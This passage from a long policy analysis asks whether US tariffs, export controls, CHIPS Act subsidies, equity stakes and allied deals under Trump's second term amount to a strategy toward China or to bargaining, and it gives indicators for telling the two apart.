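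Congress is also investigating what happened. Jensen Huang answered questions on December 1 and 3, in a week when Nvidia executives faced about 25 hours of questioning (EconoTimes, *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia's China-Related Chip Risks*, 2026). Lutnick agreed to appear before Scott's committee on December 10 and then backed out. Scott called this "troubling and potentially telling" and threatened to compel him to testify (*US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026, citing Politico). Three people familiar with the talks said the White House had first told Lutnick not to attend (EconoTimes, *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia's China-Related Chips*, 2026). The committee has now arranged a sworn, transcribed interview for December 17 (Stanciuc, *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December*,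 2026). Lutnick could then clarify whether he held back the listing on his own initiative or to protect the truce.

### Factions or incoherence

Some of this conflict is ordinary. Commerce promotes American exports as well as restricting them, so its secretary will often focus on the lost sale when the Pentagon considers an export dangerous. The departments also don't divide neatly into those that want deals and those that want controls. Bessent, who pressed for the Megaspeed listing, is also the administration's chief negotiator with Beijing.

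The length of the dispute and the way it ended are less ordinary. According to Bessent, four agencies had wanted for months to list Megaspeed. At least two of them, State and Defense, had seats on the committee and could have proposed the listing, voted for it and taken the dispute to the president. Commerce acted only after the dispute had reached the newspapers and the Senate. This is strong evidence against a single plan for export controls in Trump's second term, but weaker evidence for bargaining, because Lutnick's reported worry about the trade war is only one of several possible reasons for the delay.

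Trump's government can coordinate when it wants to. USTR timed its 2026 replacement tariffs closely and kept them within the truce's 20% ceiling. On tariffs, the agencies appear to share an aim, but much of that aim is to preserve the agreement with Beijing.

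## Sixth test: whether investment at home and terms for allies fit the aim

A tariff on Chinese magnets makes them more expensive, but building a magnet factory in Texas still requires money, trained workers and refined rare earths from outside China. Export controls also depend on allies adopting similar controls.

A government with a plan would invest in producing at home the goods it taxes or restricts, and would offer its allies terms good enough to persuade them to join. One that was bargaining would invest wherever it could get a good deal, and would charge its allies too.

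### What the CHIPS Act paid for

The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, two months before his first broad chip controls. The act provided $39 billion to help companies build factories in the United States and $11 billion for research. It also created a 25% tax credit for spending on chip factories and their equipment.

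The Commerce Department examined each applicant's finances and plans, then agreed on milestones the company had to reach to receive each part of the money, such as installing machines or reaching a level of production. Samsung's award for its Texas factories was about $4.7 billion, or 12.8% of the expected investment. The tax credit could be worth more than the award. On a $10 billion factory where all the spending qualified, it would come to $2.5 billion.

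By the end of January 2025, Commerce had awarded $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the total at $31.7 billion, so nearly all of the money was awarded during Biden's term. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion by April, including $7.9 billion to Intel. Eleven other companies had completed 24 milestones, all before their contractual deadlines, and had 125 left.

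TSMC's first Arizona factory has been making advanced chips in volume since late 2024, and Intel began production at a new Arizona plant in 2025. Other projects are years behind. Micron has moved the opening of its first New York factory from 2028 to late 2030. The Congressional Research Service found that several companies had waited for federal money before going ahead, and that others lacked workers. TSMC, for example, could not find enough people in Arizona who knew how to install chipmaking equipment, a shortage that a tariff would not have solved. It wanted to bring in workers from Taiwan, but local construction unions objected until the two sides reached an agreement that reportedly included support for training.

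Biden's spending closely matches his export controls, since he subsidised at home the same kind of product he withheld from China. Although the programme was slow, this half of the test is strong evidence that his administration was pursuing a strategy.

### What Trump kept and what he cut

In March 2025 Trump asked Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act, arguing that tariffs were a better way to make companies build. Congress instead raised the act's tax credit to 35% that July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said awards should cover 4% or less of a project's value, but the Congressional Research Service had found no factory award publicly cut or withdrawn by July 2026. Unless Congress extends the larger credit, it will apply only to factories whose construction begins before December 31, 2026.

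The research programme fared worse. Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the programme's $11 billion. Most of that was for Natcast, a non-profit that was setting up a national research centre with shared equipment for making and testing new chips. Commerce said Biden's officials had created Natcast illegally. GAO does not settle the legal question, but it found that at least two years of planning were lost in the change and that Commerce had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements. Commerce has since given $900 million of research money to three companies in return for shares, and has preliminary agreements worth about $2 billion for quantum computing.

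The law that raised the chip credit also cut support for clean energy. It ended the $7,500 credit for buyers of new electric cars and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects. Battery makers kept their credit, with new limits on Chinese involvement. American factories still get help to produce batteries, but they have lost some of their customers. Cutting demand for electric cars fits poorly with the 100% tariff on Chinese ones, which shields American carmakers from competition.

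Tariffs on materials and machinery also make the factories more expensive to build. A company that needs $40 million of imported steel for a new plant pays another $20 million at the 50% rate Trump set in June 2025. Companies have also paid an extra 25% on most Chinese industrial machinery since 2018. Trump exempted chipmaking equipment from his April 2025 tariffs, which suggests officials saw the problem, at least for chips.

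### The government as shareholder

Trump has added government shareholdings in companies to US industrial policy. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, counts 30 deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025. The Commerce Department took part in 17, more than any other department.

The government's largest stake is in Intel. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. By July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion, more than four times that amount (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*).

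The Intel deal is harder to defend as industrial policy. In exchange for the shares, Commerce dropped every milestone that Intel had not yet reached. It then treated all six of Intel's projects as complete, because the company had already spent as much on them as the award was worth. Intel had put off its Ohio factory until about 2030, and Commerce can no longer use the award to hold the company to any date. The deal does have one strategic term, which lets the government buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company's stake in its factory business falls below 51%. That discourages Intel from selling the part of the company that matters most to national security.

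The Pentagon's deal with MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, is much better designed. In July 2025, the Pentagon bought $400 million of shares, promised to buy the magnets from a new factory, and guaranteed a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for the main magnet metals for ten years. If the market price is $70, the Pentagon pays the other $40. The guarantee protects MP Materials from China's rare-earth companies, which can sell at a loss long enough to bankrupt a new competitor. CFR's *The Shareholder State* presents the deal as an example of how to combine several kinds of support, because shares alone do not provide a factory with customers or a stable price.

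### Strategic gaps or deals on offer

The choice of industries supports the strategy reading. The United States imports 72% of its rare earths from China, and Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. Chips and minerals are where Washington has put much of its money. Of the nine projects that received CHIPS Act factory money between August 2025 and July 2026, seven were for metals or magnets:

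| Company | Grant | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| USA Rare Earth | $277 million, plus a $1.3 billion loan | Mine in Texas; metal and magnet plants in Oklahoma and South Carolina |
| Bosch | $225 million | Power chips in California |
| Crucible Metals | $210 million | Metal refinery in Tennessee |
| Vulcan Elements | $50 million | Magnets in North Carolina |
| Powerex | $3 million | Packaging of power chips in Pennsylvania |

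GAO found that Commerce chose these projects by its published criteria and gave most weight to economic and national security. But it also found that when Commerce set the size of an award, it considered for the first time how much equity the company would hand over. USA Rare Earth gave the government shares worth $277 million, the same amount as its grant. Who owns a magnet plant's shares does not affect whether the plant fills a gap in American supply, so this factor has more to do with the government's return than with China.

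The choice of companies is also hard to explain. *How the US Is Using Equity Stakes to Support Domestic Critical Minerals*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, objects that the government is picking winners without a competitive process. *Mining Billions in the Dark* (2026), from Public Citizen, a campaign group critical of the administration, notes that a venture capital firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner funded Vulcan Elements. That does not show that Vulcan was a bad choice, and America does need magnets, but an open competition would have answered the suspicion of favoritism.

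Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies as a condition* that the Commerce Department planned in July 2026 to require shares from seven more technology companies in return for federal money. Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, refused when the department demanded control of it. DeHaven (2026) points out in *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt* that refusing is harder for a company that needs a federal permit or is waiting for promised money.

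CFR supports government shareholdings in principle, but argues that Washington began buying shares before it had rules for valuing, managing or selling them. It also notes that in early 2026 the government disbanded the Compass Fund, its main investor in early-stage mining technology, while other agencies were buying stakes in mining companies. The government therefore seems to have chosen industries to fill strategic gaps, but its choice of companies and terms seems to have depended more on which deals were available.

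### Whether the truce bought useful time

These investments also show how far the United States has used the 2025 truce to find other sources of rare earths. By March 2026 the US Export-Import Bank had issued $15 billion in letters of interest for minerals projects, the Energy Department had provided $7 billion in loans, and the Pentagon had committed $2.8 billion to eight mines and refineries, according to Chatham House's *To secure critical minerals supply governments need to take a stake* (2026). In August Trump announced another $3 billion.

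A letter of interest does not guarantee a loan, however, and these projects take years. When MP Materials announced its deal, it expected to start up the new magnet factory in 2028, after Bessent's period for reducing dependence on China, which ends by October 2027. The $7.4 billion Tennessee refinery backed by the Korean metals company Korea Zinc should eventually process 11 critical minerals, but it will also need years of construction.

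The minerals programme is the best evidence in this test of strategy in Trump's second term. It addresses the weakness that forced Washington to make concessions in 2025, and it would make little sense if the administration expected to secure rare earths from China indefinitely through soybean deals.

### Why chip controls need allies

The machines that make advanced chips come from a few companies in three countries. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make other essential equipment. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan.

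In October 2022 Biden stopped American companies from selling China equipment for making advanced chips, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell much of theirs. In January 2023 the three governments privately agreed to close this gap. They published no joint text, and each acted under its own law. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Dutch began to require them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. They had already kept the next generation, extreme ultraviolet machines, from China.

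The agreement had weaknesses. American companies were under stricter rules than their competitors for nine to eleven months, and Chinese chipmakers used the time to stock up. The rules on repairs also differed, so Dutch and Japanese engineers could keep servicing some machines that Americans could not. But the agreement gave allies a clear benefit for joining. When Biden extended US authority over foreign-made chip equipment in December 2024, he exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had controls of their own.

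Biden did not always treat allies so carefully. His tax credit for electric cars required assembly in North America, which angered South Korea and the European Union. But his policy on chip equipment is what we would expect if the strategy reading were right.

Trump's policy has been harder for allies to follow. In late September 2025, a day after BIS published its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands with a blacklisted Chinese owner. The Dutch gave their own reasons, but American officials had been pressing them about the company for months. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and European carmakers ran short of them. Within weeks Washington suspended its rule as part of the truce, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

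Washington has also made exceptions for its allies' factories in China. CEPA describes a licence that lets TSMC keep sending American equipment to its Chinese plants as "a concession to reality", because carmakers and other industries depend on the chips. The exception is reasonable, but together with the sale of H200s to China, it makes it harder to ask the Dutch to give up sales.

### What allies pay

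The 2025 tariff deals gave the European Union, Japan and South Korea a rate of 15% on most goods. Those rates depended largely on IEEPA, but USTR has proposed the same 15% as a maximum in its excess-capacity case. Ordinary goods such as toys would face a tariff of up to 15% if they came from Japan and up to 20% if they came from China. For industrial machinery, the rates would be 15% and 45%. Of that 30-point gap, 25 points come from the 2018 tariff and only five would come from Trump's second-term tariffs.

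That is a small reward for being an ally. Japan and South Korea got no such reward on steel, since the 50% tariff of June 2025 applied to them as well as to China. In January 2026, before the Supreme Court ruling, Harrell put the headline rate on China at about 55% and argued that China would almost certainly continue to face higher tariffs than most countries. He was right, but mainly because of tariffs Trump imposed in his first term.

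In return for their 15%, partners also promised to invest in the United States:

| Partner | Pledge | If the partner falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $550 billion | The United States may raise its tariff |
| South Korea | $350 billion, including $150 billion for shipbuilding | The United States may raise its tariff |
| European Union | $600 billion by 2028 | No penalty in the text; private companies would do the investing |
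| Taiwan | $250 billion from companies, plus $250 billion in credit guarantees | Companies that do not build get no duty-free chip quota |

The Japanese pledge gives Washington the most control. The US president chooses the projects, and Japan has 45 business days to provide the money. The two countries split the proceeds equally up to a set amount, after which the United States keeps 90%. One of the first projects is a $33 billion gas power plant in Ohio, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheets*. The 9.2-gigawatt plant could supply several very large data centres, so it may help American AI companies, but it does not replace anything the United States buys from China. Trump described the pledge as a payment when he said that Japan had "bought down" its tariff.

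The South Korean pledge looks more strategic, because China builds more than half of the world's new ships, the United States builds very few, and South Korea has the engineers and shipyards that American industry lacks. The European pledge can hardly be enforced, since the European Commission cannot order companies to build factories abroad.

### The Taiwan chip agreement

The January 2026 agreement with Taiwan ties tariffs to construction more closely than any of the other deals. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade & Investment* (2026), a Taiwanese company building a chip factory in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying Section 232 chip tariffs. Once the factory is finished, the quota falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

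Suppose the factory will make 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) a year. The company can import 250,000 wafers' worth of chips duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterwards. If the finished factory runs at full capacity, its output makes up the difference, and the company can still supply American customers with 250,000 wafers' worth of duty-free chips. The company therefore has a reason to finish the factory, and its customers do not lose supply in the meantime. This carefully designed incentive fits the strategy reading well. But its value depends on future chip tariffs, because the tariff Trump imposed in January 2026 is narrow.

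A second agreement, in February, added Taiwan's plan to buy $84.8 billion of American energy, aircraft and equipment by 2029, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) quotes a clause that also requires Taiwan to adopt new rules to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching China. The agreement needed review by Taiwan's legislature, where tariff cuts for American cars were still stuck in July, according to Shu's *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains* (2026).

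The investment is going ahead. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its US plans, bringing them to $265 billion and 12 factories and packaging plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January agreement. But TSMC had committed $65 billion under Biden and another $100 billion in March 2025, ten months before the agreement. It also had commercial reasons to expand: its largest customers are American, and the tax credit had just risen to 35%. In September Taiwan's economy ministry said Taiwanese companies were planning a further $20 billion of investment in the US, mostly in chips and AI servers, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026).

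Taiwan's agreement with the United States has not given it certainty. USTR's November proposal includes a 15% tariff on Taiwanese goods, which could rise to 25% if Taiwan misses its targets, the broadcaster TVBS (2026) reported. Messingschlager (2026), in *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, sees a military danger in this kind of pressure. The agreement gives the United States a larger stake in Taiwan's safety, which should help deter China. But if Beijing concludes that American support is negotiable, it may test whether a limited blockade would lead Washington to press Taiwan for concessions.

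### A bloc or a bill

Several deals require partners to follow American policy on China. In October 2025 Malaysia and Cambodia promised to align with US export controls and to stop their companies from supplying what the United States withholds. They also agreed to adopt or match certain American import restrictions on other countries. Harrell adds that the European Union promised new export controls on China in return for easier access to American AI chips, and that Britain made commitments on investment screening.

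These clauses are the best evidence that Trump is building a bloc by pressure. A government that wanted only money would have little reason to ask Cambodia for export controls. In December 2025, the administration also launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the chip supply chain. By November 2026 it had 25 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, and Taiwan was taking part without having signed, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026).

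Malaysia's experience shows why partners might instead see the deals as a burden. It signed its deal on October 26, 2025, and four days later Washington agreed to suspend one of the controls that its partners were supposed to respect. BIS's chip rule of November 2026 treated Malaysia as a smuggling risk. Six days after the rule took effect, USTR proposed a tariff of up to 18% on Malaysian goods, only two percentage points below the rate for China. BIS may well be right about the smuggling, and promising to enforce controls is not the same as enforcing them. But Malaysia received little in return for siding with Washington.

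If Washington were trying to build a bloc, it should lower a partner's tariff as that partner cooperates more. Japan has restricted exports of its chip equipment since 2023 and promised $550 billion in investment, yet it still faces a proposed 15% tariff, the same maximum as Switzerland. The Gundermann objection, that the November findings will hurt efforts to deal with excess capacity, applies most strongly to countries like Japan, whose help Washington needs. Trump's treatment of allies in his second term therefore looks more like bargaining than strategy. The main exceptions are the chip quotas for Taiwan and the export-control clauses. Both would be stronger evidence of strategy if Washington kept its own controls in place and gave visibly lower tariffs to partners that enforced theirs.

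## What each reading predicts for technology supply chains

A manufacturer that expects a US tariff to last has good reason to move its factory out of China. One that expects Washington to trade the tariff away will look for something cheaper to do in the meantime. The two readings therefore lead to different forecasts:

| | If the measures form a lasting plan | If the measures are open to bargaining |
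|---|---|---|
| Companies | Build factories outside China | Reroute goods, stockpile and wait |
| Chinese parts in what Americans buy | Fall, even in goods from other countries | Stay high while direct imports from China fall |
| Factories in the US and allied countries | Grow in the industries that tariffs protect | Grow mainly where there is a subsidy or strong demand |
| China | Develops its own substitutes | Develops substitutes faster, and buys foreign products during each pause |

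These forecasts test what companies believe, which may differ from what officials intend. If a government had a sincere plan that nobody trusted, companies would behave as if the government were bargaining.

### An invented factory

In a hypothetical example, a company can spend $100 million on an American plant that makes power supplies for servers. The plant will earn $15 million a year if the tariff on Chinese power supplies stays and $3 million a year if it is removed. The company discounts future money at 10% a year, so a profit that continues indefinitely is worth ten times its yearly amount today.

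| $ million | Tariff certain to stay | Tariff certain to go | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Value today of all future profits | 150 | 30 | 90 |
| Cost of the plant | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gain or loss | +50 | −70 | −10 |

The plant is worth building if the tariff is certain, but not at even odds. The company can also wait a year and build only if the tariff has survived. That gives it an even chance of gaining $50 million a year from now, which today is worth

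0.5 × $50 million ÷ 1.10 ≈ $23 million

Waiting is therefore worth about $33 million more than building now. If *p* is the probability that the tariff stays, building now is worth 120*p* − 70 and waiting is worth 45.5*p*, in millions of dollars. Building now breaks even when *p* is 58%, but it is better than waiting only when *p* is above 94%.

The example leaves out competitors, who might build first, and it assumes that the company learns within a year whether the tariff will last. If the tariff stayed open to negotiation, the company might never find out, and it would never build if the odds stayed even. In the meantime it could take steps that are cheap to reverse, such as buying several months' worth of Chinese power supplies before the next tariff increase or moving the last stage of assembly to Vietnam.

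Importers behaved much like this in 2025. Many of them held Chinese goods back from customs during the roughly five weeks of the 125% tariff (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein 2026, *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*). An importer who expected that rate to last would have had little reason to keep goods in a warehouse. In the weeks after the April 2 announcement, importers also switched from suppliers in countries with very uncertain tariffs to suppliers in countries with more predictable tariffs, according to research cited in *Tariff Pass-Through and Import Reallocation* (Ahn, Rotunno and Ruta 2026).

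### Who paid the tariffs

Most studies find that American importers paid nearly all of the 2025 tariffs. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, compared goods whose tariffs rose sharply with goods whose tariffs rose less. In their main estimate, the price importers paid rose by 90% of the tariff, and their other estimates range from 80% to 100%. Hinz, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *America's Own Goal*, used records of more than 25 million shipments and put the American share at 96%. They also found that when the US suddenly imposed tariffs of up to 50% on Brazil and India, exporters there kept their prices and sold much less. The American share may have fallen a little during 2025, from 94% to 86% according to estimates in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026).

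The economist Caroline Freund disagrees. Using monthly data for 50 countries, she finds that foreign exporters absorbed 40% to 50% of the tariff increases. The main difference is that she gives more weight to products with more trade. Suppose one exporter sells $91 million of bedsheets and absorbs half of a tariff, while nine others sell $1 million each and absorb nothing. The average exporter absorbs 5% of the tariff, but the exporters together absorb 45.5%. In her WITA column, *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*, Freund reports that Indian makers of cotton bedsheets faced a tariff increase of 28 percentage points and cut their prices by 16%.

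Average import prices can also fall without any exporter offering a discount. Ahn and colleagues found that American buyers moved to cheaper suppliers, some of which sold lower-quality goods, while individual suppliers did not lower their prices.

Who paid the tariffs affects the forecasts, though it does not show which reading is right. An importer who bears 90% of a tariff has a stronger reason to find another supplier than one whose supplier absorbs half of it. Freund finds that dominant exporters absorbed the most, 50% to 65%. If she is right, tariffs on products that China dominates are more useful as leverage, and less effective at moving supply chains, than most economists think.

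### Where the imports went

China's share of US goods imports fell from 23% in December 2017 to 7% in December 2025, according to Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal. NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* (2026), a summary of work by the economists Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman, gives the share as 12% in late 2024. About two-thirds of the fall therefore came before Trump's second term, and tariffs changed little between 2019 and the start of that term.

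That earlier decline fits the strategy forecast fairly well. FRED's *U.S. Imports of Goods by Customs Basis from China* (2026) shows, for example, that imports from China fell by 20.3% in 2023, a year with no new round of tariffs. By then companies had had several years to move production, although American demand for goods was also falling from its pandemic peak. The 29.9% fall in 2025 is less informative, because a very high tariff cuts purchases at once whether or not buyers expect it to last.

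It is also uncertain how much of the 2025 fall the tariffs caused. When Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimated each country's response separately, they found the tariffs cut Chinese exports to the United States by 30%, roughly the whole fall. In their model of the wider economy, which assumes exporters everywhere respond alike, tariffs account for only 1.3 of the 7 percentage points of import share that China lost.

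Several other countries now sell more to the United States in a month than China does. The first three figures below are records from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026). China's figure is a monthly average for the year to September 2026, calculated from a total in 何's *臺灣對美出口創35年首見超越中國 輝達供應鏈成雙面刃* (2026).

| Supplier | US goods imports in a month |
|---|---|
| Mexico, July 2026 | $60.5 billion |
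| Vietnam, July 2026 | $26.4 billion |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | $25.7 billion |
| China, monthly average | $23.4 billion |

Some of the apparent gains come from the choice of dates. Mexico's share of US imports rose from 13.8% in the first two months of 2025 to 16.9% in the same months of 2026, according to Mexico News Daily's *One country is winning the US-China trade war*. But Mexico's sales to the US grew by only 4.2%. Its share rose mostly because total US imports fell 15% from early 2025, when importers were rushing to buy before the tariffs took effect.

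A plan to build up allied suppliers should have moved trade particularly towards allies, but Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found no such pattern. They estimate that Cambodia, Thailand, Vietnam, Bangladesh and Indonesia gained most from the 2025 tariffs, and that Taiwan was among the five biggest losers. The tariffs did not favour allies much either. In December 2025 US tariffs averaged 15.1% on Australia, India and Japan, its partners in the Quad security group, and 8.1% on countries other than China with which it has no special defence relationship. These results count against the strategy reading for 2025.

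### Chinese parts in other countries' goods

US trade statistics generally record a product under the country where a manufacturer last changed it substantially, so they can overstate how much Americans have reduced their reliance on Chinese goods. Suppose a factory in Vietnam assembles a $100 internet router from $70 of Chinese parts. The statistics count $100 from Vietnam and nothing from China. If Americans replaced all their purchases of $100 routers made entirely in China with these, direct router imports from China would fall by 100%, but the Chinese content would fall by only 30%.

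China's exports to Vietnam rose by nearly 23% in 2025 and those to Thailand by more than 20%, according to S&P Global. *Rerouted Supply, Uneven Absorption* (Martín Espejo, 2026) found that in most regions the growth in imports from China since 2019 has leaned more towards factory inputs than consumer goods. Rerouting would produce both patterns, but so would ordinary growth, since Vietnamese factories also use Chinese parts in goods for Europe or for Vietnam itself. Gopinath and Neiman treat the balance between real production and relabelled Chinese goods as an open question.

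Companies can usually assemble Chinese parts into products in Vietnam legally, although relabelling Chinese goods as Vietnamese is illegal. Equitable Growth's *The costs of the Trump administration's tariffs diverge for countries and industries* (2026) describes a 40% penalty that Trump announced in July 2025 for goods sent through a third country to avoid tariffs. The penalty was imposed under IEEPA and ended with the other IEEPA tariffs. The United States still has no general limit on Chinese parts in products assembled in other countries. A government that wanted to reduce its dependence on China would need such a limit, at least for sensitive goods. The evidence on Chinese content therefore favours the bargaining forecast, but there is too little of it for a firm conclusion.

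### China's record surplus

China has made up for its lost American sales elsewhere. The United States took 11% of Chinese exports in 2025, down from 19% in 2018, S&P Global reports. Yet China's total trade surplus reached a record nearly $1.2 trillion in 2025. It came to about $1.16 trillion in the first eleven months of 2026 and is likely to set another record, according to ABC News' *China’s trade surplus edges closer to last year’s record* (2026). CNA's *China's trade surplus hits record US$1.16 trillion as exports stay strong* (2026) attributes the strong exports partly to the global AI boom.

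The surplus fits both readings, since a sincere plan can fail and a negotiator might never have expected to reduce China's excess capacity.

### Factories and jobs

Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal report that American factory employment fell by 0.53% in 2025, from 12.76 million in 2024, a loss of about 68,000 jobs. Construction is a better sign of what companies expect, because a new plant takes years to pay for itself. Spending on factory construction roughly tripled between early 2021 and mid-2024, while Congress introduced subsidies for chip and battery plants and the tariffs on China hardly changed. It declined in 2025, the year of the highest tariffs, though some decline was likely anyway as chipmakers finished their buildings and began to install equipment.

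This pattern is close to what the bargaining reading predicts. A grant or tax credit lowers the cost of a plant even if the tariff later disappears, so it can persuade a company to build when a tariff alone would not. According to the Reuters story in The Standard, the on-and-off use of tariffs probably reduced companies' incentive to bring manufacturing home.

Tariffs also make American factories more expensive to run. Gopinath and Neiman calculate that the 2025 tariffs on inputs raised manufacturers' costs by the equivalent of a 1.06% tax on production, or 3.9% for makers of heavy trucks, which use a lot of imported steel and parts. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein found that a 10% duty on imported inputs leads American producers of consumer goods to raise their prices by about 2.6%, but that this takes nine to twelve months. They estimate that about 26% of a tariff is eventually passed on to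 the prices consumers pay for goods.

Studies of the 2018 and 2019 tariffs pose another problem for the strategy reading. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's review of them finds no increase in employment in the most protected industries and regions, and job losses in places that foreign retaliation hit hard. One of the studies, by Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, found that protection created some jobs, but that more expensive inputs and retaliation destroyed more. Those tariffs have lasted, so keeping tariffs in place is evidently not enough to raise factory employment, at least in the first few years. Weak employment is therefore little help in choosing between the readings, and weak construction is more informative.

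### AI servers

The growth of server imports from Taiwan is the largest recent change in US technology trade, and tariffs explain little of it. In the year to September 2026, Americans bought $282.5 billion of goods from Taiwan and $280.8 billion from China. Taiwan had not been ahead over a full year since 1991, 何 reports. Taiwan's September sales were 89.2% higher than a year earlier, mainly because of Nvidia chips and the servers that contain them.

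Computers and telecoms equipment entered the United States almost entirely duty-free in December 2025, and Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's estimates imply that the tariffs alone would have reduced Taiwan's exports. American companies' spending on AI data centres is the likelier cause. Total US goods imports reached a record $365.3 billion in October 2026. Capital goods, which include computers and machinery, made up $13.4 billion of that month's $21.1 billion increase, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Goods Imports Hit Record $365.3 Billion in October* (2026). *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects the record to Trump's push for American leadership in AI, which conflicts with his aim of reducing the trade deficit.

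The duty-free treatment fits both readings, since American data centres need the servers and a negotiator would gain little from taxing them. But it is awkward for a plan to secure supply, because it concentrates production in Taiwan, which China claims. About 63% of Nvidia's production spending goes to Taiwanese companies, according to Bloomberg data in 台灣產經新聞網's *台灣對美出口首度超越中國，AI 需求與關稅政策重塑全球貿易版圖* (2026). Some assembly is moving, and in April 2025 Nvidia announced plans to build AI supercomputers in Texas with the Taiwanese manufacturers Foxconn and Wistron. But AI servers also contain Chinese parts, such as circuit boards and the optical devices that connect machines, so buying from Taiwan does not remove China from the supply chain.

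### Chips

The supply chain for advanced chips comes closest to what the strategy reading predicts, because American capacity is growing at plants funded by the CHIPS Act and at TSMC in Arizona. Subsidies and demand from American customers account for most of that growth.

Older-generation chips fit the bargaining forecast better. China's exports of integrated circuits doubled in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade hit 4.99 trillion yuan in November* (2026). Higher prices probably account for part of that increase, and foreign companies such as Samsung also make chips in China. Still, US policy has not stopped Chinese chip factories from finding customers.

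The 50% US tariff applies to Chinese chips imported on their own. It generally does not apply to a Chinese chip inside a washing machine from Thailand, because the whole machine enters at the rate for Thai washing machines. Like the company in the example, an appliance maker considering replacing its Chinese chips has reason to wait until USTR announces the additional tariff for June 2027.

### Chip-making tools

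Controls on chip-making tools have been among the most durable US measures, so the strategy reading should fit them well. The controls restricted what China could buy but also led to heavy stockpiling. China bought $49.6 billion of chip-making equipment in 2024, 35% more than the year before, according to the industry association SEMI. Chinese chipmakers bought what they still could because they expected the controls to become stricter, so stockpiling does not prove that buyers expect a measure to disappear.

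China is also replacing foreign chipmaking tools. Naura, its largest maker of them, roughly doubled its revenue between 2022 and 2024. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The same month, it reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which had not yet produced working chips, though officials hoped it would do so by 2028.

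Beijing would want its own tools under either reading, since lasting controls and unpredictable ones both make it risky to rely on foreign suppliers. For Washington, a lasting control has the advantage of keeping the best foreign machines out of China while Chinese engineers try to copy them. A control that lasts a few weeks, like the one on design software in 2025, gives China the same reason to develop its own tools but denies it very little.

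### Magnets

Rare-earth magnets are the strongest evidence from Trump's second term for the strategy reading's forecast. New American plants are under way, and the government has dealt with the problem that makes the hypothetical company wait. The Pentagon's agreement guarantees MP Materials a price and a buyer for ten years, whatever happens to tariffs or the truce.

Suppose, in the invented example, that such a guarantee raised the plant's yearly profit without the tariff from $3 million to $12 million. The plant would then be worth $120 million even if the tariff ended, more than it cost to build. If the tariff were equally likely to stay or go, building now would be worth $35 million after subtracting the plant's cost, and waiting a year would be worth about $32 million, so the company would build at once.

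The guarantee does not bring magnets any sooner, but the new plants do not rely on companies believing that Washington will keep a tariff.

### Indicators to watch

Direct imports from China will say little, because they fall under both readings. The following signs are more useful:

| Indicator | What would support the strategy reading | What would support the bargaining reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on older-generation Chinese chips, due by May 24, 2027 | A high rate with no link to the talks | Another delay, or a low rate after a deal |
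| Final excess-capacity tariffs | Limits on Chinese parts in goods from other countries | Lower rates in return for purchases or investment |
| Factory construction without federal grants | A sustained rise in the protected industries | Little growth outside subsidised plants |
| Imports before truce deadlines | Steady orders | A rush before each deadline and a slump after it |
| Support for magnet makers | Price guarantees for more companies | Less support once China sells more rare earths |

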